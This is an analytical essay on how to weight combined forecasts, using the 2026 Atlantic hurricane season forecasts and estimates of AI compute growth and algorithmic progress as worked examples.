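To use unit weights, a forecaster needs to know which predictors matter and in which direction. In a hurricane season forecast, El Niño would get a weight of −1 and Atlantic warmth +1, with both predictors measured in standard deviations from normal. The sum can rank seasons from quiet to active, but the forecaster still needs past data to convert it into units of storm activity.

### When unequal weights are worth using

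A plain average does badly when one source is much worse than the others or adds no information to them. Qian and colleagues give an example with two forecasts. One uses the only variable that affects the target, and the other uses only the target's historical mean. If the variable accounts for half of the target's variation, a plain average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error 25% higher than that of the good forecast alone. If it accounts for 80%, the average's error is twice that of the good forecast. In such cases, the right approach is to find the best forecast and use it.

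In other cases each source has information that the others lack, and the best combination is more accurate than any single source. Qian and colleagues argue that much of the puzzle comes from using a method designed for one of these situations in the other. Finding the best combination requires more data than finding the best source, because the forecaster has to estimate a weight for every source and not just identify the most accurate one.

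Estimated weights have also beaten the plain average in some comparisons. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two were more accurate than the plain average. In the M4 competition, the second-place method used 42 features of each time series to learn how to weight nine forecasting models. It could learn from all 100,000 series, so it had far more evidence than a forecaster estimating weights from a single series.

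Past errors can help improve a combined forecast even if the weights stay equal. Weigt and Wilfling used patterns in each forecast's past errors to predict its next error, corrected the forecasts, and then took a plain average. With settings fixed in advance, this reduced the mean squared error by 5.1%. Choosing the best settings with hindsight would have reduced it by 17.9%, which they treat as an upper limit.

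### Compromises between equal and estimated weights

Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equality:

final weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × equal weight,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, an estimated weight of 80% for one of two appraisers becomes 65%. Shrinkage reduces the noise in the weights but also gives up some of the benefit when the sources really do differ.

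If one appraiser's error variance is twice the other's and there are 10 past valuations, equal weights and estimated weights both have a mean squared error 12.5% above the minimum. Weights halfway between them are about 6% above it. With 10 past valuations, the halfway weights beat both alternatives whenever the weaker appraiser's typical error is between about $12,200 and $17,900. Outside that range, they beat only one of the two.

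Dropping the worst source is even simpler. Suppose a buyer has two equally good appraisers and is considering a third, and all their errors are uncorrelated. Adding the third to a plain average helps only if the third's error variance is less than 2.5 times that of either of the others. Wang and colleagues report several studies in which selecting the better forecasts improved the combination. They also describe a method by Lichtendahl and Winkler that removes models less accurate than a simple benchmark and avoids pairs with highly correlated errors. Diebold and Shin's method sets some weights to zero and moves the rest towards equality.

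Forecasters can also cap the weights. Ruling out negative weights already prevents any single weight from exceeding 100%, and a lower cap, such as 70%, would limit the error if the source that looked best had just been lucky. In one group of studies that Wang and colleagues review, combinations with no negative weights were at least as accurate as the plain average and better than other regression-based combinations.

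Qian and colleagues suggest treating the plain average as a candidate forecast alongside single sources and estimated combinations. Their method gives more weight to candidates that have been accurate so far, so it can stay close to the plain average when that works well and move away from it when another candidate does better.

### Weights for AI forecasts

AI forecasters have few scored outcomes from which to estimate weights. With five sources and six scored outcomes, the formula above gives estimated weights a mean squared error five times the lowest possible. If the five sources were equally accurate and their errors uncorrelated, estimated weights would do no better than picking one source at random, whereas the plain average would have a fifth of that mean squared error.

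Equal weighting is a sensible starting point for combining AI forecasts that estimate the same quantity. A forecaster can still leave out a source that measures something else or has a serious known fault. Other adjustments to the weights have to rest mainly on evidence other than past accuracy, such as the quality of a study's data and the width of its stated interval. They should be largest where the sources clearly differ.

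For example, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year, and a 2025 study by Ho and different colleagues estimated it at sixfold. The 2024 study's much narrower interval is a good reason to favour it, and the precision weights calculated earlier gave it 93% of the weight, for a combined estimate of about threefold. Equal weights on a logarithmic scale give 4.1-fold. Moving the precision weights halfway towards equality gives the 2024 study about 72% of the weight and a combined estimate of about 3.5-fold, which makes some allowance for the chance that its interval is too narrow.

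## How hurricane forecasters combine opposing climate signals

Colorado State University's forecasters have about 40 years of data and get one new outcome a year. That is too little data to weight climate signals from past errors alone, so they also rely on physics and judgement. El Niño and a warm Atlantic had opposing effects in both 2023 and 2026, but 2023 was a busy season and 2026 produced a single hurricane.

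### Wind shear and warm water

El Niño affects Atlantic storms mainly by changing the wind. According to Colorado State University's *Seasonal Hurricane Forecasting* (2026), warm water in the central and eastern tropical Pacific shifts the ocean's thunderstorms eastward. This changes air circulation throughout the tropics and strengthens westerly winds high above the Atlantic, while the trade winds near the surface still blow from the east. The difference between the upper and lower winds is called vertical wind shear, which Klotzbach and colleagues measure between heights of about 1.6 and 12 kilometres. A hurricane needs its thunderstorms stacked around one centre, and strong shear pushes the top of the storm away from the bottom.

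Warm Atlantic water supplies the heat and moisture that storms need. It also lowers air pressure and weakens the trade winds. Strong trade winds, in turn, cool the surface by increasing evaporation and mixing in colder water from below. In spring 2026, they removed most of the unusual warmth from the Caribbean.

The Atlantic's temperature relative to other tropical oceans also matters. Air tends to rise over the warmest parts of the tropics, which helps storms form, and to sink elsewhere. An Atlantic 0.5°C above its own average may still be a poor place for storms if the tropics as a whole are 1°C above theirs. In its August outlook, NOAA (2026) judged that exceptional heat across the tropics had probably cancelled the benefit of a slightly warm Atlantic, and might have made Atlantic temperatures a minor hindrance.

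To calculate accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), forecasters square each storm's maximum wind speed in knots every six hours, add up the squares and divide by 10,000. A storm that holds 50 knots for a day adds 1 unit, and one that holds 100 knots adds 4. A single long-lived hurricane can therefore change a season's total substantially. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy lifted the season's ACE to 87, close to normal, despite a strong El Niño.

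Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane activity would still have large errors even if forecasters knew the conditions in both oceans perfectly. According to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026*, the Colorado State team estimates that the factors in its models explain 50% to 60% of the yearly variation in Atlantic activity. If so, the typical forecast error is still 63% to 71% as large as the error from predicting an average season every year.

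### Colorado State's June 2026 forecast

The June forecast combined the forecasts of six separate methods, called schemes. The first is a regression on two measurements taken in May. One is the temperature of the eastern Atlantic, which has a correlation of 0.57 with ACE. The other is the low-level wind over the tropical central Pacific, which has a correlation of −0.57. Strong trade winds there bring cold water to the surface and hinder El Niño, while weak ones help it develop.

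The team tests this scheme with hindcasts. For each past season, it fits the regression to all the other seasons and then predicts the missing one. Unlike a strict hindcast, this lets later seasons inform the forecast of an earlier one, but it excludes each season's own outcome from the fit. From 1979 to 2025, these hindcasts had a correlation of 0.66 with actual ACE. Two uncorrelated predictors, each with a correlation of 0.57 with ACE, could have reached 0.81. The result is lower partly because the two predictors share some information, and partly because a regression is less accurate for seasons it wasn't fitted to.

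Klotzbach and colleagues note that the best predictors of hurricane activity don't necessarily have the highest individual correlations with it. A good predictor explains variation that the others don't. Suppose a forecaster already has one predictor with a correlation of 0.57 with ACE, which explains 32% of the variation. Adding a second predictor with a correlation of 0.50 with ACE but 0.90 with the first raises the explained share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Instead adding one with a correlation of just 0.30 with ACE but none with the first raises the share to 41%.

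Four more schemes use climate models from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, the UK Met Office, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) and the Italian research centre CMCC. Each model starts from conditions on 1 May and predicts ocean temperatures for August and September. A regression then converts the predicted Atlantic and Pacific temperatures into ACE. The sixth scheme averages the outcomes of six earlier years, called analogs, that had a moderate or strong El Niño and a near-average tropical Atlantic. The analogs are 1957, 1965, 1987, 1997, 2009 and 2015.

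| Scheme | Atlantic input | Pacific input | ACE forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | −0.6 SD in May | +0.3 SD (wind, May) | 93 |
| ECMWF | +2.0 SD | +2.8 SD | 99 |
| UK Met Office | +3.5 SD | +2.0 SD | 122 |
| JMA | +2.6 SD | +2.6 SD | 106 |
| CMCC | −0.3 SD | +2.5 SD | 30 |
| Analog years | near average | moderate to strong El Niño | 59 |
| Average of the six | | | 85 |
| Published forecast | | | 70 |

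SD means standard deviations from normal. Both inputs to the statistical scheme pointed to a slightly quiet season, so they didn't conflict. The signals did conflict in three of the climate models, which combined a strong El Niño with a very warm Atlantic.

The climate-model schemes disagreed mostly about the Atlantic. The Japanese and Italian models predicted almost the same Pacific conditions, but their Atlantic temperatures were 2.9 standard deviations apart and their ACE forecasts differed by 76 units. If their regressions are similar, each standard deviation of Atlantic warmth adds about 26 units to the ACE forecast. Each regression weights the opposing signals from the two oceans by their effect sizes, and the average then determines how much each scheme counts.

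The plain average gives the four climate models two-thirds of the total weight, although they share a design and so may share errors. Averaging those four first, then weighting that average equally with the statistical scheme and the analogs, would lower the result from 85 to 80.

The team published 70 because it favoured the analog years over the higher schemes. To get from 85 to 70 by changing only the analog scheme's weight, a forecaster would have to raise it from 17% to about 65%. The team's two reasons were that the tropical Atlantic had cooled and that El Niño was developing rapidly. The climate models had started from conditions on 1 May, so some of that cooling was new information by 10 June. But all four models had already predicted a strong El Niño, so lowering the forecast for it risked counting the same evidence twice.

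The ECMWF model also predicted wind shear, and its September forecast had the strongest shear in a record going back to 1981 over the main development region, the belt of tropical Atlantic and Caribbean where most major hurricanes form. The scheme built on this model still gave a fairly ordinary ACE of 99 because its regression uses only ocean temperatures. The Ai2 Climate Emulator, a new AI model of the atmosphere, also predicted strong shear. It took its ocean temperatures from ECMWF, so it was not an independent check, and the team left it out of the six-scheme average.

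### How the 2026 season turned out

The Atlantic produced ten named storms (those with sustained winds of at least 39 miles per hour), but only one, Isaias, became a hurricane. Colorado State found in its assessment, released on 19 November, that no season since 1925 had had so few hurricanes, according to The Rio Times' *Atlantic Hurricane Season Is Unusually Quiet* (2026). *El Niño Giveth and Taketh Away* (Shanahan, 2026), a newsletter article, reports an accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) of 20.2, taken from the National Hurricane Center's season table.

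The forecasting teams gave each range below a roughly 70% chance of containing the outcome. NOAA gives ACE as a percentage of the long-term median, about 97 units, so its figures are approximate.

| Forecast | Named storms | Hurricanes | Major hurricanes | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona, April | 17–23 | 7–11 | 3–5 | 114–196 |
| NOAA, May | 8–14 | 3–6 | 1–3 | 44–112 |
| Klotzbach and colleagues, June | 8–14 | 3–7 | 1–3 | 37–114 |
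| NOAA, August | 7–13 | 2–6 | 0–2 | 29–87 |
| Outcome | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

NOAA and Colorado State were right about the number of named storms and major hurricanes, but every range for hurricanes and accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) was too high. Colorado State lowered its forecast again in July and still overestimated the season.

These misses are weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow, because the same quiet season caused all of them. Colorado State describes the uncertainty in ACE with a Weibull distribution, a skewed curve that allows no negative values. A Weibull curve that fits the June range gives about a 5% chance of an ACE of 20 or less, so a team that forecasts every year should expect a season that quiet about once in 20 years.

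The team used its judgement to cut the forecast from the plain average of 85 to 70, which reduced the error from 65 units to 50. The analog scheme missed by 39 units and the CMCC scheme by only 10. One season is far too little evidence to give either scheme more weight in 2027.

### A close forecast from a doubtful input

The CMCC scheme gave the most accurate ACE forecast, but its Atlantic input was probably wrong. The Italian CMCC model predicted that the Atlantic would be slightly cooler than normal in August and September, but WLRN reports that its temperatures rose well above average at the peak of the season. KSL's *Super El Niño will vanish by next hurricane season* (2026) likewise reports that the ocean quickly became warm enough for powerful storms, but El Niño's winds then suppressed them.

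Suppose the Atlantic was actually one standard deviation above normal. At about 26 units per standard deviation, the correct input would have raised the scheme's forecast from 30 to 64. That forecast would have been 44 units too high, probably because the scheme's regression underestimated the effect of such a strong El Niño. The cool Atlantic input hid that error by lowering the forecast.

The scheme can be partly defended because NOAA found in August that the main development region was much less warm than the tropics as a whole. The CMCC model's input of −0.3 may therefore have represented the Atlantic's influence on storms better than the other models' +2.0 to +3.5. But the CMCC model was predicting the ocean's actual temperature, not its warmth relative to the tropics, so the scheme would have been right by luck.

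To decide whether to trust this scheme next year, a forecaster should check its ocean temperature and ACE forecasts separately. An accurate ACE forecast would be evidence for both the climate model and the regression if the predicted temperatures were also accurate, but little evidence for either if they were wrong.

### Whether the same weights fit 2023 and 2026

In May 2023, NOAA (2023) gave a 40% chance of a near-normal Atlantic hurricane season, with 30% for above normal and 30% for below. El Niño, which tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, was 93% likely, but the Atlantic was warm, which tends to strengthen them. Since 1995, 19 of 28 seasons had been above normal, so NOAA's evidence lowered the chance of another from a base rate of 68% to 30%. The season was above normal, with an accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) index of about 146.

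In May 2026, NOAA gave a 55% chance of a below-normal season, 35% for near normal and 10% for above normal, according to Scientific American's *NOAA predicts quieter Atlantic hurricane season for 2026* (2026). Only 4 of the 31 seasons from 1995 to 2025 had been below normal. Raising that 13% base rate to 55% is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8. By August, NOAA had raised the chance to 75%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20 from the same base rate.

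The 2023 odds were nearly flat because opposing causes can offset each other while the uncertainty about both remains. Suppose a warm Atlantic is expected to add 40 units of ACE, give or take 20, and El Niño is expected to remove 40, give or take 20. The best estimate is an average season, but if the two errors are unrelated, the uncertainty is about 28 units, more than for either cause alone. Someone who saw only the central estimate might think conditions were normal.

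A fixed set of weights could explain why the Atlantic had more influence in 2023 and El Niño had more in 2026, because the inputs were very different. In June 2023, the Atlantic's main development region was 1.21°C above normal, about twice the warmest anomaly that NOAA's models had predicted in May for the season's peak. In June 2026, it was only 0.17°C above normal. The 2026 El Niño was also exceptionally strong. Shanahan reports that the Pacific averaged 2.46°C above normal from August to October, the highest value for those months since 1950, compared with about 2.0°C in 1997 and 2015.

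A simple equation can reproduce both seasons:

ACE = 97 + 87 × Atlantic warmth − 37 × El Niño strength,

with both measured in degrees Celsius above normal. The starting value is the long-term median. Klotzbach and colleagues call the El Niño of 2023 strong, so this calculation puts it at 1.5°C, the threshold for that label. The equation then gives 97 + 105 − 56 = 146 for 2023, in line with the actual total. For 2026 it gives 97 + 15 − 91 = 21, about one unit too high.

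I chose these weights to fit the two seasons, and two weights can match almost any two seasons with different inputs, so the close fit is weak evidence. The 1997 and 2015 seasons provide a better test. In both years, the tropical Atlantic was close enough to average for Colorado State to use them as analogs. With an El Niño of 2.0°C and no Atlantic anomaly, the equation gives 23 for each, which is 18 and 40 units below the actual totals of 41 and 63. Errors of that size are normal for seasonal forecasts, so fixed weights are still a reasonable explanation of all four seasons.

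But both errors were in the same direction. Weights that fit 2026 predict too little activity in the earlier El Niño years, which would happen if each extra degree of El Niño warming suppresses storms more when El Niño is already very strong. NOAA warned in August that a record El Niño could have effects nobody had observed before. Lowry (2026) reports in *One Factor Stands Out in Making 2026 One of the Least Active* that wind shear over the Caribbean and deep tropical Atlantic was then far higher than in any other season on record. That supports a stronger effect, but four seasons are too few to rule out chance.

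In September, Klotzbach told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the explanation for the quiet season was "almost 100% El Niño". El Niño is clearly the main reason 2026 was below normal. But earlier seasons with a strong El Niño had an ACE between 33% and 89% of the median, while 2026 reached only about 21%. The extra suppression must have come from El Niño's record strength, from chance or from some other condition in the Atlantic.

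### A random forest outside its data

The University of Arizona's April 2026 forecast of 155 ACE units was off by 135, about four times the method's usual error. From 2008 to 2025, the method was off by an average of 33.1 units, which was better than the 42.1 from always predicting the average of the previous five years.

Each decision tree in the team's random forest sorts past seasons into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Pacific was more than 1.7°C above normal. The tree forecasts a new season by averaging the outcomes of the past seasons in the matching group. The forest then averages the forecasts of all its trees.

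This procedure can't follow a trend beyond the data. Suppose 1.7°C is the highest dividing line in any of the trees and the warmest past season reached 2.0°C. A new season at 2.5°C then falls into the same groups as a season at 2.0°C and gets the same forecast. If the extra half degree suppresses more storms, the forecast won't reflect it. The forecast also can't fall below the quietest season in the data.

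The Arizona team noted that its El Niño input for 2026 was the highest in its model. Its Atlantic input was among the highest, and the team compared the combination to 2023. It also noted that the Atlantic was cooler than in 2023 and El Niño was stronger. Both differences should reduce hurricane activity, yet the forecast was very similar to the team's 2023 forecast. A random forest with no comparable El Niño seasons in its training data could easily produce that result.

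Poor extrapolation probably explains only part of the error, because the Atlantic input was probably also too high, at least for the early part of the season. The April forecast assumed one of the warmest Atlantics in the model's data, but in June NOAA found the main development region only 0.17°C above normal.

A linear regression extrapolates by extending its straight line beyond the data. At 37 units per degree, for example, the equation above would lower predicted ACE by another 17 units as El Niño strengthened from 2.0°C to 2.46°C. The actual relationship may not stay linear, however, and three of Colorado State's four climate-model regressions also came out far too high.

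Forecasters can at least check whether this year's inputs fall within the range of the seasons used to build the method. If an input falls outside that range, the method's past accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it is now, so forecasters should give its forecast less weight or a wider uncertainty range.

### The relative El Niño index

In February 2026, NOAA switched from the Oceanic Niño Index to the Relative Oceanic Niño Index for measuring El Niño. The older index is a three-month average of how far a region of the central tropical Pacific is above or below its normal temperature. The relative index subtracts the same figure for the whole tropics, then rescales the result so that it varies about as much as the original temperatures did. If the Pacific region is 2.0°C above normal and the tropics are 0.6°C above, the relative index is 1.4°C before rescaling.

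The reason for the change is similar to the reason for measuring the Atlantic's relative warmth. El Niño affects the wind by moving thunderstorms, which respond to temperature differences between regions. When all the tropical oceans are warm, the older index can overstate El Niño's effect on the atmosphere.

The new index appears to take the 2023 El Niño out of the "strong" category, though Klotzbach and colleagues still describe it as strong. NOAA defines a strong event as one with a relative value of at least 1.5°C, and it says in its August 2026 outlook that all such events except the one in 1965 produced below-normal seasons. The 2023 season was above normal, so NOAA's statement can be true only if that year's El Niño was below 1.5°C on the relative index.

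How forecasters classify 2023 changes the historical evidence considerably, because it is the only busy hurricane season since 1950 that might count as having a strong El Niño. By August 2026, NOAA put the chance of a strong or very strong El Niño at 90% and the chance of an above-normal hurricane season at 5%.

The physical argument for the new index is good, but NOAA adopted it after forecasters already knew that the 2023 season had been an exception, and a new definition that removes an exception will always make the past look more consistent. The 2026 season can't show whether the new index predicts better, because that El Niño set a record on both indices and both indicated a quiet Atlantic. A better test would be another year in which the whole tropics are hot and the two indices give different signals.

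A forecaster who switches to the relative El Niño index also has to estimate both weights again. The tropical average includes the Atlantic, so a warm Atlantic slightly lowers the relative El Niño value. The index then includes some of the Atlantic's influence, and the two predictors overlap in a new way. The weights of 87 and 37 above came from the older index and would give the wrong answer with the new one.

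## How reliable the AI indicators are

AI forecasters have to infer most of their indicators from incomplete records, whereas hurricane forecasters can measure the Atlantic's temperature with buoys and satellites. Outsiders can't count the operations in a company's latest training run, and no instrument measures algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually estimate it from compute and capability, so an error in either figure also changes the estimate of algorithmic progress.

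### Counting compute

Compute leaves records at several stages before a model is released. A company buys chips, installs them in a data centre, supplies them with power and uses some of them to train a model. Forecasters mostly want to know about the training run, which is the hardest stage to observe.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use hardware and spending trends that multiply to 3.75-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold for the training compute of notable models. The small differences between these rates compound, giving 36-fold, 53-fold and 69-fold growth over three years. The rates also measure different things, and training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if companies train for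 longer or give the runs a larger share of their chips.

Most research compute doesn't go into final training runs, so the share that does can change a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. If the share for final runs rose to 20%, those runs could double in size without any new chips, and a forecaster who tracked only chip sales would miss the increase.

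Spending is easier to check because publicly traded companies publish audited accounts. But a forecaster needs prices to convert dollars into computing operations. If spending grows 2.5-fold while the price of compute rises by 25%, the amount of compute only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index fits AI research, and that estimates of AI developers' spending on research compute don't yet cover several years.

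Power supply sets an upper limit on the compute a training run can use. A data centre with 100 megawatts can power 50,000 chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, works at 40% of that speed and trains for 90 days, the training run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% of full speed for 60 days, it uses half as much. The power supply is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the chips were only used to answer customers' questions.

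Outsiders can do better when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. For an ordinary language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers of closed models often publish neither number. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models released since 2024 as uncertain and ask AI companies to publish the missing figures. The largest training runs grew fourfold a year over the past decade, and a forecaster who applies that rate to the closed models of 2026 assumes that the trend has continued.

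### Estimating algorithmic progress from past models

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues starts from an equation that relates a language model's error to its size and training data:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. To represent algorithmic progress, the study replaces N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which both grow exponentially with the calendar year. It then finds the growth rates that best fit several hundred past models. If a 2023 model predicts text better than its size and data would suggest, the study attributes the difference to better algorithms. The estimated gain was about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

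This method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's co-authors, calls the assumption clearly false. METR researcher Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. If the factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate, the gain would be only about 12% a year.

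Epoch AI also gives the 2024 study a much wider 95% interval, calculated from updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. With this interval, the study's standard deviation on a logarithmic scale rises from 0.27 to about 0.96, almost the same as the 2025 study's. Its precision weight falls from the 93% calculated earlier to about 52%, and the combined estimate rises from threefold to fourfold a year. This calculation is rough because the new interval is lopsided, but there is no longer much reason to prefer the 2024 study for its precision.

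The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues uses a different equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the capability gained from each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The three model families used to estimate k were generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. To find b, the researchers subtracted k × ln(training compute) from the capability of each leading model. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the study's yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

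Twelve models are a small basis for k, and the paper tried several alternatives:

| Method in the 2025 study | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA | 5× | 2–10× |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4× | 1–10× |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 7–50× |
| Average k from all three (main estimate) | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from every model with a compute estimate | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
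| Direct comparison of equally capable models | about 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Using every model to estimate k probably makes k too high, because models with more compute also tend to have newer algorithms. A k that is too high makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The single regression includes the release date to account for this, but it is affected by the overlap between compute and algorithms noted earlier. The same team, using the same dataset, got central estimates ranging from 2.7-fold to 20-fold depending only on the method.

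The direct comparison needs no value for k. The researchers grouped models into narrow bands of capability and measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach each band fell. Only a few models in each band determine this rate, so chance affects it a great deal. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that drop repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

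The level of performance that researchers choose as a target also affects how much progress they attribute to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a 2020 image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, who found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. Better algorithms would have looked less important if the target had been easier, because even old methods would soon have reached it as compute grew. If the target had been hard enough, old methods might never have reached it, and algorithms would have got nearly all the credit.

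### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

Catching up may be easier than moving the frontier. Developers can train a smaller model on a leading model's answers (distillation). They also know that the leading model's performance is possible, and they may learn how its makers achieved it. Forecasting how soon a smaller company could match today's best model requires the catch-up rate, but forecasting the best models requires the rate of progress at the frontier, which MIRI didn't try to measure.

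The method resembles the 2025 study's direct comparison. It uses capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and compute estimates from Epoch AI's database. For each score threshold, it fits a line through the models that successively lowered the compute needed to reach that score. The median yearly gain is 16-fold, and a weighted average of the gains' logarithms gives 57-fold.

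The higher figure depends heavily on one threshold. At 45 points, the fitted line implies a gain of about 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3 reached that score first with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Leaving out that threshold reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary of these results.

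Errors in the compute data also tend to raise the result. The method picks the models with the least compute, so a model with underestimated compute can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, early versions of the analysis gave gains of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

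One critic of the post pointed out that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer each question. Missing data on closed models may also bias the result, though the critic and MIRI disagree about the direction. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute, which would make that part of the trend less steep.

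A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a fast rate of improvement in training efficiency. A smaller Qwen3 model, released 7.5 months after a larger Qwen2.5 model, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But one pair of models shows only that such a gain is possible, especially since the researcher picked both for being efficient for their time.

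MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. MIRI turned this into a forecast that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, and MIRI predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, so the two sides disagreed more about how far to trust the method than about what would happen.

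Prices provide a check that doesn't require knowing the training compute. According to the MIRI post, a different study by Gundlach and others found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, the study attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. This favours the lower end of MIRI's range, though it is evidence about the cost of running models, which can change at a different rate from the cost of training them.

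### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates give the same rate for small and large models. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested versions of their equation in which better algorithms increase the benefit of each extra unit of compute, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this because, in their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute.

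They first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the gains from separate improvements. They trained small models with and without innovations such as better optimisers, which adjust a model's parameters during training. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7-fold, but all the changes together delivered only 7.9-fold, because some overlapped. Including generous estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of around 290 unexplained.

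Scale could close most of that gap. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the training compute of leading models in 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from the LSTM to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come steadily from new ideas came from a few old ideas that had larger effects as training runs grew.

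The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, so applying the results to models trained with around 10^23 FLOP extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the result substantially. The study also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be responsible for most of the progress.

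Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency improves by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are about twice as efficient at every size, so their efficiency doesn't improve at all. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who quotes either has to name the baseline.

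AI companies could measure all this more accurately, but they publish little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessing in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues put it at 3.5-fold. The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none given | Small experiments extended to 2023 training runs |
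| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Benchmark performance of leading models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Best guess for all training, including later stages |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around 20×) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Studies that count only the initial training on text miss the gains from teaching models to reason, which Epoch AI puts at roughly tenfold on some tests for early reasoning models. For the best models, estimates from about twofold to tenfold a year are defensible. The higher figures are more plausible for recent years and for estimates that cover all stages of training.

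### How errors in compute reappear in algorithmic progress

Even a perfect choice of method would leave most of these estimates dependent on the compute data. Suppose that

capability growth = k × (gC + gA),

where gC and gA are the yearly growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency in natural logarithms. A forecaster can estimate capability growth and gC from data on past models and k from a family of similar models. Then gA is what is left over:

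gA = capability growth / k − gC.

Economists similarly measure productivity as a residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. An error in gC causes an equal and opposite error in gA.

On the figures in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, a yearly gain of 0.55 capability units divided by a k of 0.168 is 3.27. This is the natural log of about 26, so effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. That growth is the product of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency, so the estimate for algorithms depends on the figure used for compute. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must have grown 6.6-fold, close to the paper's own estimate. If compute grew only 2.5-fold, the same data imply 10.6-fold growth for algorithms, and if it grew sixfold, 4.4-fold.

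The errors in the two indicators are therefore correlated. Suppose the error in gC has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other inputs to gA add an unrelated error of 0.4. The error in gA then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.6 with the error in gC. The uncertainty in the sum of the two rates is 0.4, because the compute error cancels out, while the uncertainty in their difference is 0.72. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.58 for both. The data therefore constrain the combined growth of compute and algorithms more tightly than the separate estimates suggest, but constrain the split between them less tightly.

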